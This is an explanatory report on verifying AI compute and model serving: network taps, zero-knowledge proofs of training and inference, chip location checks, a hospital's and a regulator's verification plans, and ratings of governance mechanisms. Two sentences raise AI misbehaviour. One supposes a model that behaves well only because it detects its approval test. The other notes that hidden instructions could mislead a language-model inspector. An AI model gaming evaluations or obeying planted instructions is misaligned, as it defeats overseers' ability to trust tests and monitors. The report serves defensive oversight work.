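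Rival states can't decide to trust Intel or NVIDIA, as the hospital could. Commercial TEEs have known physical weaknesses, and each state also has to fear that the other altered the chips during manufacture. Naci Cankaya of MIRI cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The change added no circuits and was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

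Cankaya's 2026 working draft proposes a method that avoids shared chips. Each state checks the other's output against its own small computers. The only parts that both have to inspect are simple optical ones, such as splitters that copy the light in a fibre and diodes that let it pass in only one direction.

### Recording all traffic and replaying a sample

Totals, such as the amount of computing a data centre has done, reveal little about whether it followed the rules. An approved model that writes propaganda for a covert influence campaign uses about as much computing as one that writes advertisements. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every single pass through a model:

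1. The prover groups its AI servers into units, some as small as a few hundred chips. Each unit can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
2. A *network tap*, a device that copies passing traffic, hashes everything on those cables. It has no software to attack and does not interpret the content.
3. Only the hashes leave the building. The prover keeps the plaintext, along with a manifest that states what each range of hashes stands for.
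4. The verifier later picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them.
5. The prover feeds the matching plaintext into a sealed evaluation environment in its own data centre. This contains at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
6. Each computer compares the plaintext with the hashes and the manifest, reruns the claimed computation, and checks whether the work was permitted.
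7. If all three agree, an answer in a format fixed in advance comes out. When nothing is wrong, this can be as little as a list of the challenged hashes.

A prover that can't supply plaintext matching a hash fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different result, or the three computers' results don't match each other, the two states have to investigate.

The tap is a rival's device inside the prover's data centre, so the prover needs to know that the tap sends out only hashes. A splitter gives the prover a copy of the tap's output, and the prover recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or strength of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover's own equipment receives the signal and resends it at random intervals. That would let the prover alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the resent signal to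 the tap, which compares it with the original.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful GPUs, which are too complex for either state to verify. The verifier's small computer therefore gives the GPU the inputs but not the output the prover claimed, so a sabotaged GPU cannot copy that output. The small computer then compares the GPU's output with the claimed one itself.

The rerun has to match exactly, because any tolerated difference would let the prover hide data in its traffic. The prover has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the chips divided the work, and the batch size. With this information, another processor can repeat the additions in the same order and get the same bits. Cankaya has done this for Qwen3 4B, a small model, but did not optimise the program for speed.

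A verifier can easily check that a model is on the approved list, but deciding whether its answers served a forbidden purpose takes judgement. The draft suggests using a language model as the inspector, though the prover could try to mislead it with instructions hidden in the text it inspects.

A tap also captures only what crosses the cable. The verifier could optionally fill a server's spare memory with random data and demand random pieces of it back within a deadline. A server's own memory responds in roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. There is no known demonstration that a probe on a data-centre network can tell these response times apart.

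Cankaya would replace the sealed environment with zero-knowledge proofs if generating them took little enough computation. He calculates that 100 GPUs from a fleet of 200,000, generating proofs at zkLLM's speed, could prove about 11,000 requests a day to a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

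Many of the components exist. For example, Deutsche Börse uses taps to record and timestamp traffic on its exchange network. The complete system is only a design, and the draft includes a request for experts to find its mistakes.

### An adversary that can't afford to be caught

No defence could stop a hostile state from running even one forbidden computation. Cankaya instead assumes a *covert adversary*, a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary cheats only if it expects to stay hidden, so the verifier can deter it by making sure that

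probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose twenty times as much from exposure as it could gain from cheating, any detection probability above 5% is enough to deter it. The verifier also needs to catch the prover only once in all the checks made while the cheating continues. But the prover can reduce this advantage by building a copy of the system and practising until an attack works reliably.

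The risk of being caught won't deter a government that plans to leave the agreement as soon as it has a decisive lead, or one that expects nobody to act on the evidence.

The design also depends heavily on people. Guards or cameras must record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and watch the cables and the outer perimeter. Inspectors examine random samples of the optical parts, in a laboratory if necessary. Tamper-evident seals are only an additional layer, because Cankaya doubts they can stop a highly capable state.

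Sensors must detect radio and acoustic signals, since a prover could use them to send data past the tap. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below a kilobit per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a 1 TB model would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The sealed environment has to be far stricter, because the verifier's computers inside it handle the prover's secrets and even a few leaked bits could matter. It might occupy only three server racks, which would make it easier to guard.

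Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also wants installation to take weeks or months. Nobody has yet built a system that could show whether these targets are achievable.

The most awkward unsolved problem is telling a malfunction from cheating. A hash that doesn't match could mean fraud, a software bug, or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the rate of silent hardware errors at about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a training run of ten million GPU-hours would have between 100 and 1,000 of them, and a cheat could try to disguise deliberate changes as hardware errors.

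Cheating carries little risk if the verifier excuses every mismatch, but the agreement soon collapses if it treats each one as a violation. Cankaya proposes tests to learn what ordinary false alarms look like, and a procedure, agreed in advance, in which the prover discloses more and more until the cause is clear. He does not specify the details of that procedure. The verifier can abuse faults too, because its computer can leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing and blocking an answer. The two states would need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

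### Proving a training run without opening it

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove how a developer trained a model. It requires neither a sealed environment nor access to the developer's data. The system would prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, whereas FlashProve proves a whole-number version of a model's answers.

1. Before training, the developer publishes

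   Hash(Hash(specification) ‖ dataset root ‖ initial weights root)

The developer commits to a private specification of the model's architecture and every operation in a training step. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which ties the commitment to real machines. During every later step, the GPUs calculate Merkle roots of six sets of activations in each layer, and the developer adds the roots to a public chain of hashes. A network tap separately hashes the traffic between servers, because without this independent record a developer could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never took place. The auditor then picks steps at random, and random values within them to check. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats each chosen step, and proves that the chosen values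 match the published roots and follow from the declared arithmetic.

The proof checks a matrix product by recalculating randomly chosen entries, including their rounding. It doesn't use the random-vector check, which compares A(Br) with Cr, because the two sides round at different points and the check would usually reject a correct floating-point product. If 1% of the product's entries are wrong, recalculating 4,605 of them misses every error with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰. A change to a single entry would almost certainly go unnoticed.

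Enforcing a limit on total computing takes fewer checks. Each proof includes a running total of operations, which may not exceed the declared maximum. A developer that secretly trains on twice the declared data has to use undeclared examples in about half of its steps, so seven random checks have a 1 − 1/2⁷ chance of catching it, or about 99%.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of that comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. They measured this overhead at 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, then extrapolated to a model almost 60 times as large. They estimated the overhead of hashing and proofs rather than measuring it, and their figure of 36 months for a deployable proof of concept is also an estimate.

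They dispute the view that such proofs are impractical, but accept Baker and colleagues' earlier estimate that, with existing methods, zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Their method avoids much of that expense by proving very little of the run. By their figures, proving one full step, even with sampling inside it, would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours. Their example budget allows ten such proofs in a run of 100,000 steps, plus about 10,600 smaller checks.

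The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or traffic between GPUs in the same server. These are large gaps, since Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick are both mixture-of-experts models and developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Large training runs usually split each layer among the GPUs in a server. The tap can't capture the traffic between those GPUs, and the available ways of keeping its additions in a fixed order cut its speed by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the effect on total training time to be small, but they haven't measured it, and the 2–10% estimate doesn't include it.

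Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Backpropagation is the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. The paper calls producing such a proof its riskiest milestone and says failure would mean redesigning the protocol.

### Building chips for verification

The states could instead add verification to the hardware. Proposals include accelerators that attest to their own work, a small chip that monitors an accelerator's memory, and network cards with an added verification chip. Hardware inside the server could observe traffic that never reaches a network tap.

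Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that regulators would have to wait six to ten years for the chip. Engineers would first have to specify and design it and prove the design correct. A factory would then have to make it, an independent body certify it, and operators install it throughout their clusters. The estimate comes from people arguing for a competing method, but the stages are real and most have to happen in order.

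A handful of companies own the relevant chip designs, which is a serious drawback for a treaty between rivals. An open design would reduce dependence on them but take even longer, because the states would have to agree on it. An open design also wouldn't prove that the factory had followed it, as the doping attack shows. Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to advanced chips that two rivals could both trust.

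### Checking where chips are

Location checks address the simpler question of whether a chip is where its owner says it is. In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within four milliseconds means the chip's key is at most 600 km away, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing. The US Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations as alternatives to pings. An industry group called the mandates "potentially infeasible", although a congressman says Nvidia told him it could meet them. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version a House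 committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also described inspections only as "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to prepare. The act is part of the annual defence bill published on 8 December 2026. The House could vote on the bill that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). It was not yet law on 9 December, but The Business Times, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), expected Congress to pass it within days.

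### What stays hidden

| Approach | What each state has to trust | What the verifier learns | What can stay hidden at a declared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and sealed evaluation | Its own small computers, the optical parts, and the guards and inspectors | Hashes, any labels the prover publishes, and the agreed answer | Small leaks past the taps, and forbidden uses that the inspection software misjudges |
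| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The proof system, the public checking program and the network tap | Commitments, declared limits, the number of layers and the model's approximate size | Very small changes, traffic inside a server, and the kinds of training not yet covered |
| Purpose-built chips | The chip's designers, factory and supply chain | Whatever the chip is designed to report | Work on older chips, and anything that a sabotaged chip leaves out |

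None of these approaches can detect a data centre that the prover has not declared. A secret site has no taps, and its owner publishes no commitments and can fill it with chips that lack verification features. The prover could pass every check at its declared sites while training a forbidden model elsewhere.

Monitoring the declared sites makes it harder to supply a secret site. If the prover has to account for all traffic, copying a model's weights to another building would leave hashes that the prover couldn't explain. This doesn't help if someone copied the weights before the taps were installed, or if the prover trained the model in secret from the start.

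States therefore need other ways to look for hidden sites. They could count chips leaving the factories and use location checks to trace them, although this would miss chips a state made in secret. Baker and colleagues also include whistleblower programmes in their framework, and an employee is more likely than a network tap to expose a secret data centre.

The same difficulty arose with older treaties. Nuclear inspectors audit declared material and visit declared facilities. Since 1997 they have also been able to take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a site it suspects, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no state has ever done so.

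## Choosing and combining the methods: two worked plans

Most buyers and regulators have an easier task than rival states because they can usually accept a chip manufacturer's key, and they can change supplier or withdraw an approval when a check fails. They still have to decide which checks are worth paying for.

### Case one: a hospital buys hosted inference

Suppose the hospital sends a million requests a month and fears that the provider will answer 1% of them with a cheaper model. It could demand a signed attestation with every answer, have somebody rerun a sample and compare activations, or ask for zero-knowledge proofs of a sample.

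Pogorelec puts the cost of a FlashProve proof at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. If the provider proves 0.1% of the answers, or 1,000 a month, the extra GPU time is between

0.001 × 70 = 7% and 0.001 × 95 = 9.5%

Proving all million answers would add 7,000–9,500%. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one substituted answer is

1 − 0.99^1000 = 99.996%

Proving every answer is therefore barely better than sampling against a provider that cheats to save money. But if a provider swaps one particular answer, sampling would miss the swap 999 times in 1,000.

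Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, reverses the same calculation to find the maximum share of false answers after n passed checks. That maximum is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk that the true share is higher. With 1,000 valid proofs and α = 5%, the hospital can conclude that the provider substituted less than 0.3% of the month's answers.

Rerunning 1,000 answers adds well under 0.1% to the month's computing, but false alarms make substitution harder to detect. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest provider averages 10 alarms a month, and one that substitutes 1% of its answers averages about 20. If the hospital opens an inquiry at 18 alarms, an honest provider reaches that threshold in about 1.4% of months and the cheating one in about 70%, so the hospital may need two or three months to catch it.

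| Method | Extra computing | Chance of catching 1% substitution within a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation of every answer | 1–40% | Close to certain, at the first false answer | Useless if the provider can forge the chip's reports |
| Activation checks on 1,000 answers | Under 0.1% for the reruns | About 70% with the false-alarm rate above | Somebody outside the provider needs the weights |
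| Zero-knowledge proofs of 1,000 answers | 7–9.5% | 99.996% | FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of every answer | 7,000–9,500% | Certain | Cost |
| Statistical tests on the text alone | Only the test requests | Not measured at 1% | Many requests, frequent false alarms |

The last method needs no help from the provider. *API-TAIL* used 200 requests to look for a provider that swaps one answer in ten. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the number of requests needed grows as 1/ε when the two models are easy to tell apart and as 1/ε² when they are not, where ε is the share of answers substituted. If that also holds for *API-TAIL*, detecting 1% would take 2,000 to 20,000 requests. *API-TAIL* also allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10% per audit. At that limit, monthly audits of an honest provider would have a 72% chance of raising at least one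 false alarm a year, so an alarm justifies asking for better evidence but not accusing anyone.

Two designs fall between activation checks and full proofs, and take less computation than the proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all of a model's activations and opens a few on request. For Llama-2-7B the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof, but the method relies on the assumption that another model's activations would be measurably different. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the scores behind each token and later proves how far they are from the full-precision model's scores, which reduces throughput by about 1%. In the paper's example, a test that detects only one false answer in a hundred has a 95% chance of exposing a provider that cheats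 on 10% of requests, given 3,000 audits. At the hospital's figure of 1% of requests, the same chance would require about 30,000 audits.

Guo and colleagues also want to catch providers that bill customers for hidden reasoning tokens the model never produced, a fraud that leaves no trace in the text. The hospital should ask the provider to prove its token counts too.

### Proofs for an open model

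If the hospital chooses an open model, it has another option. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a whole reply from a 32-billion-parameter model, including the random choice of tokens and the point where the model stopped. By Solberg's account, FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, so a provider could drop a final line such as "do not combine with warfarin" and still pass FlashProve's check.

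Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, enough for many patient records. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or $64 for 1,000 requests and $64,000 for a million. Buyers should allow some slack in these budgets, because when *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated a published test on a model with 0.27 billion parameters, it measured 89% of the reported speed.

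The provider has to serve a whole-number version of the model, which is slightly worse. Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on the MMLU exam in this form and 83.2% in its usual one. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Anyone who checks a batch can learn the prompts in it, so the hospital must insist that its requests never share a batch with another customer's. For a closed model, the weights would also leak after about 19,000 proofs. At 1,000 proofs a month each, one hospital would need 19 months to collect that many, but twenty hospitals that pooled their proofs would need less than a month.

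### The hospital's plan

1. Choose an open model, test the exact quantised file, and record the hash of its manifest.
2. Buy from a provider that rents attested machines in a large cloud company's data centre. The hospital's software rejects any answer without a valid attestation for the recorded hash.
3. Each month, pick 1,000 answers at random after they have arrived. An outside auditor reruns them and compares both tokens and activations, or checks proofs if the provider can produce them.
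4. Request extra proofs for answers involved in a clinical incident, and leave these out of the statistics because nobody picked them at random.
5. Repeat the safety test every month with fresh questions.

Attestation stops ordinary substitution immediately, and the monthly sample is there in case somebody has forged the attestations. If the model is closed, the third and fourth steps depend on the developer's cooperation, and the hospital may have to settle for statistical tests, a contract, and whatever attestation a trial programme offers.

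Several failures would still go unnoticed:

- A provider with forged attestations swaps a handful of answers a month, too few for the sample to find.
- An intruder reads prompts without changing any answers.
- The genuine model gives bad advice on a subject that the test does not cover.
- The hospital's own software attaches the wrong patient's record.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What the hospital should do |
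|---|---|---|
| The measurement changes | A software update | Stop sending patient data until somebody has reviewed the new version |
| A commitment or proof is missing | A lost record | Count it as a failed check and draw a further sample |
| An attestation or certificate is out of date | A wrong clock or a delayed update | Reject the answer and request new evidence |
| Test scores drift | Chance, or harder questions | Rerun the test on the hospital's own copy of the model |

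How far a score must fall to count as drift depends on the number of questions. With 500 questions and an original score of 92%, chance alone produces a fall of four points or more about once in a hundred months. If the provider's score falls that far but the hospital's own copy still scores 92% on the same questions, the provider's service has probably changed. If both scores fall, the questions were harder.

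### Case two: a regulator approves a version and later withdraws it

The regulator's approval file should contain the manifest's hash, the developer's signature, the attested test record and a list of measurements of the software allowed to serve the model. If providers will use zero-knowledge proofs, the file should also contain confirmation that the proof system's commitment is to the same weights.

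The approval is a signed certificate. Zhou proposes agent certificates that name the model, give start and end dates, and include a hash of the agent's complete set of tools. If the operator adds a tool, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses access. A hospital therefore could not take a model approved for answering questions, connect it to the drug-ordering system and keep the approval. The verifier checks the chain of signatures, then the tools, then the permission limits, and finally whether the certificate has been revoked. In the basic version this takes 97 microseconds, which is fast enough to do on every request.

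During service, each answer carries a signature that covers the approved hash, and the regulator publishes a status list every hour. The regulator also collects randomly chosen answers from hospitals to rerun. It should set a separate tolerance for each model, because consistency between runs varied by a factor of 5.8 in Zhou's comparison of nine models from seven providers.

Suppose the regulator finds dosage errors and withdraws the version at 10:01. Hospitals and the developer's key server accept lists up to two hours old, gateways cache a positive result for five minutes, and servers must renew their authorisation every hour.

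| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The regulator publishes the last list on which the version is valid |
| 10:01 | The regulator signs the withdrawal |
| 11:00 | The new list shows the version as withdrawn |
| 12:00 | Hospitals and the key server stop accepting the 10:00 list |
| 12:05 | The last gateway forgets its positive result |
| 13:00 | The last server's authorisation runs out |

The longest time the withdrawn version can pass as approved is the age limit plus the gateway's memory:

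120 + 5 = 125 minutes

Servers that follow the rules can keep running for up to 180 minutes, because the key server might renew an authorisation just before noon. An emergency list issued at 10:02 would help everyone who downloads it, but it would not shorten this maximum, because a hospital that already has the 10:00 list may keep using it.

These limits apply only to parties that check the list. A hospital that checks only the certificate's end date could keep accepting the version until that date, which might be a year away. If the regulator issues one-day certificates, that hospital stops accepting the version within a day.

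After 13:00 the regulator should have the signed withdrawal, the key server's log of refused renewals, receipts from the listed gateways, and a sample of later answers. An authentic answer with the withdrawn version's hash and a fresh nonce would be evidence of a breach. A provider that wants to keep running the withdrawn version secretly would more likely attach the successor's hash to its answers, and rerunning the sample on the successor should expose the substitution.

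The regulator would not notice a copy of the weights on an undeclared machine. It could also miss an unlisted gateway, or a slightly fine-tuned copy that a company uses internally under a new hash. Before the withdrawal, the regulator would have missed a model that behaved well only because it detected the approval test.

It should open an inquiry when:

- a server reports a measurement that is not in the approval file;
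- answers arrive without a model hash, or a provider's log of commitments has a gap;
- a hospital keeps presenting status lists close to the age limit;
- scores at one provider move while those at the others stay level;
- the supposed successor makes the same unusual mistakes as the withdrawn version.

### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

In September 2026, Ansari assessed how ready such methods are for governing deployed models. The study covers six mechanisms for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari compared academic papers with the May 2026 documentation for Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI, and chose the more cautious rating where the two disagreed.

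| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying technology in production | 15 | Access control, output filters, signed tool calls |
| 2. Near-term | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling, roughly 2–3 years | 2 | TEE attestation of inference |
| 3. Requires R&D | Important parts are missing, roughly 5–10 years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference, hardware-backed certificates for each answer |
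| 4. Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

Some of the fifteen don't give outsiders signed evidence they can verify. Ansari counts evaluation reports as deployable because providers offer them, although no vendor signs the results. Signed tool calls let a provider's own system recognise its earlier output, but outsiders can't yet verify them.

To test the ratings, a second person rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the others. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With so few mechanisms, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. The study's most important finding is supported by the ratings against adversaries, which nobody repeated.

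For those, Ansari combined three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because the state can build its own servers and ignore a platform's records, filters and limits. Only TEE attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits offer partial protection against such a state.

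The hospital's provider is probably a deployer of medium capability. The matrix lists only TEE attestation and signed tool calls as adequate against such a deployer, which supports making attestation the hospital's everyday check. But it lists TEE attestation as only partial against a weaker deployer, which makes little sense if the stronger deployer can do everything the weaker one can. Individual cells therefore deserve less confidence than the overall pattern.

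### Ratings that newer results change

Ansari placed zero-knowledge proofs in the third category because researchers had demonstrated them only on small models and the cost at frontier scale was far beyond commercial use. In November, Anthropic published FlashProve's proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, which removes the first reason, and sampling largely removes the second. By Ansari's definitions, the method is now "near-term" but not yet "currently deployable", since no major provider is known to use it in production. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims at production services, but its fastest reported check, 10.1 milliseconds, was on a reference circuit of 64 rows, which is tiny compared with a language model's computation.

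The evidence behind the "near-term" rating for TEE attestation is also changing. The vendor documents Ansari reviewed showed no confidential inference at OpenAI, but OpenAI has since begun testing it with customers. Specialist companies already sell attested inference, but the four-vendor sample didn't include them. The rating still fits the large providers until one of them makes attested inference generally available.

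The adversary ratings for zero-knowledge proofs also need revising. Ansari rated the proofs inadequate against every deployer because no vendor offered them, not because a deployer could forge them. Neither a provider that offered them nor a state could fake a proof for a sampled answer without breaking the cryptography. But a state could run a forbidden model on machines where nobody asks for proofs, so the finding that no mechanism is adequate against a state still holds.
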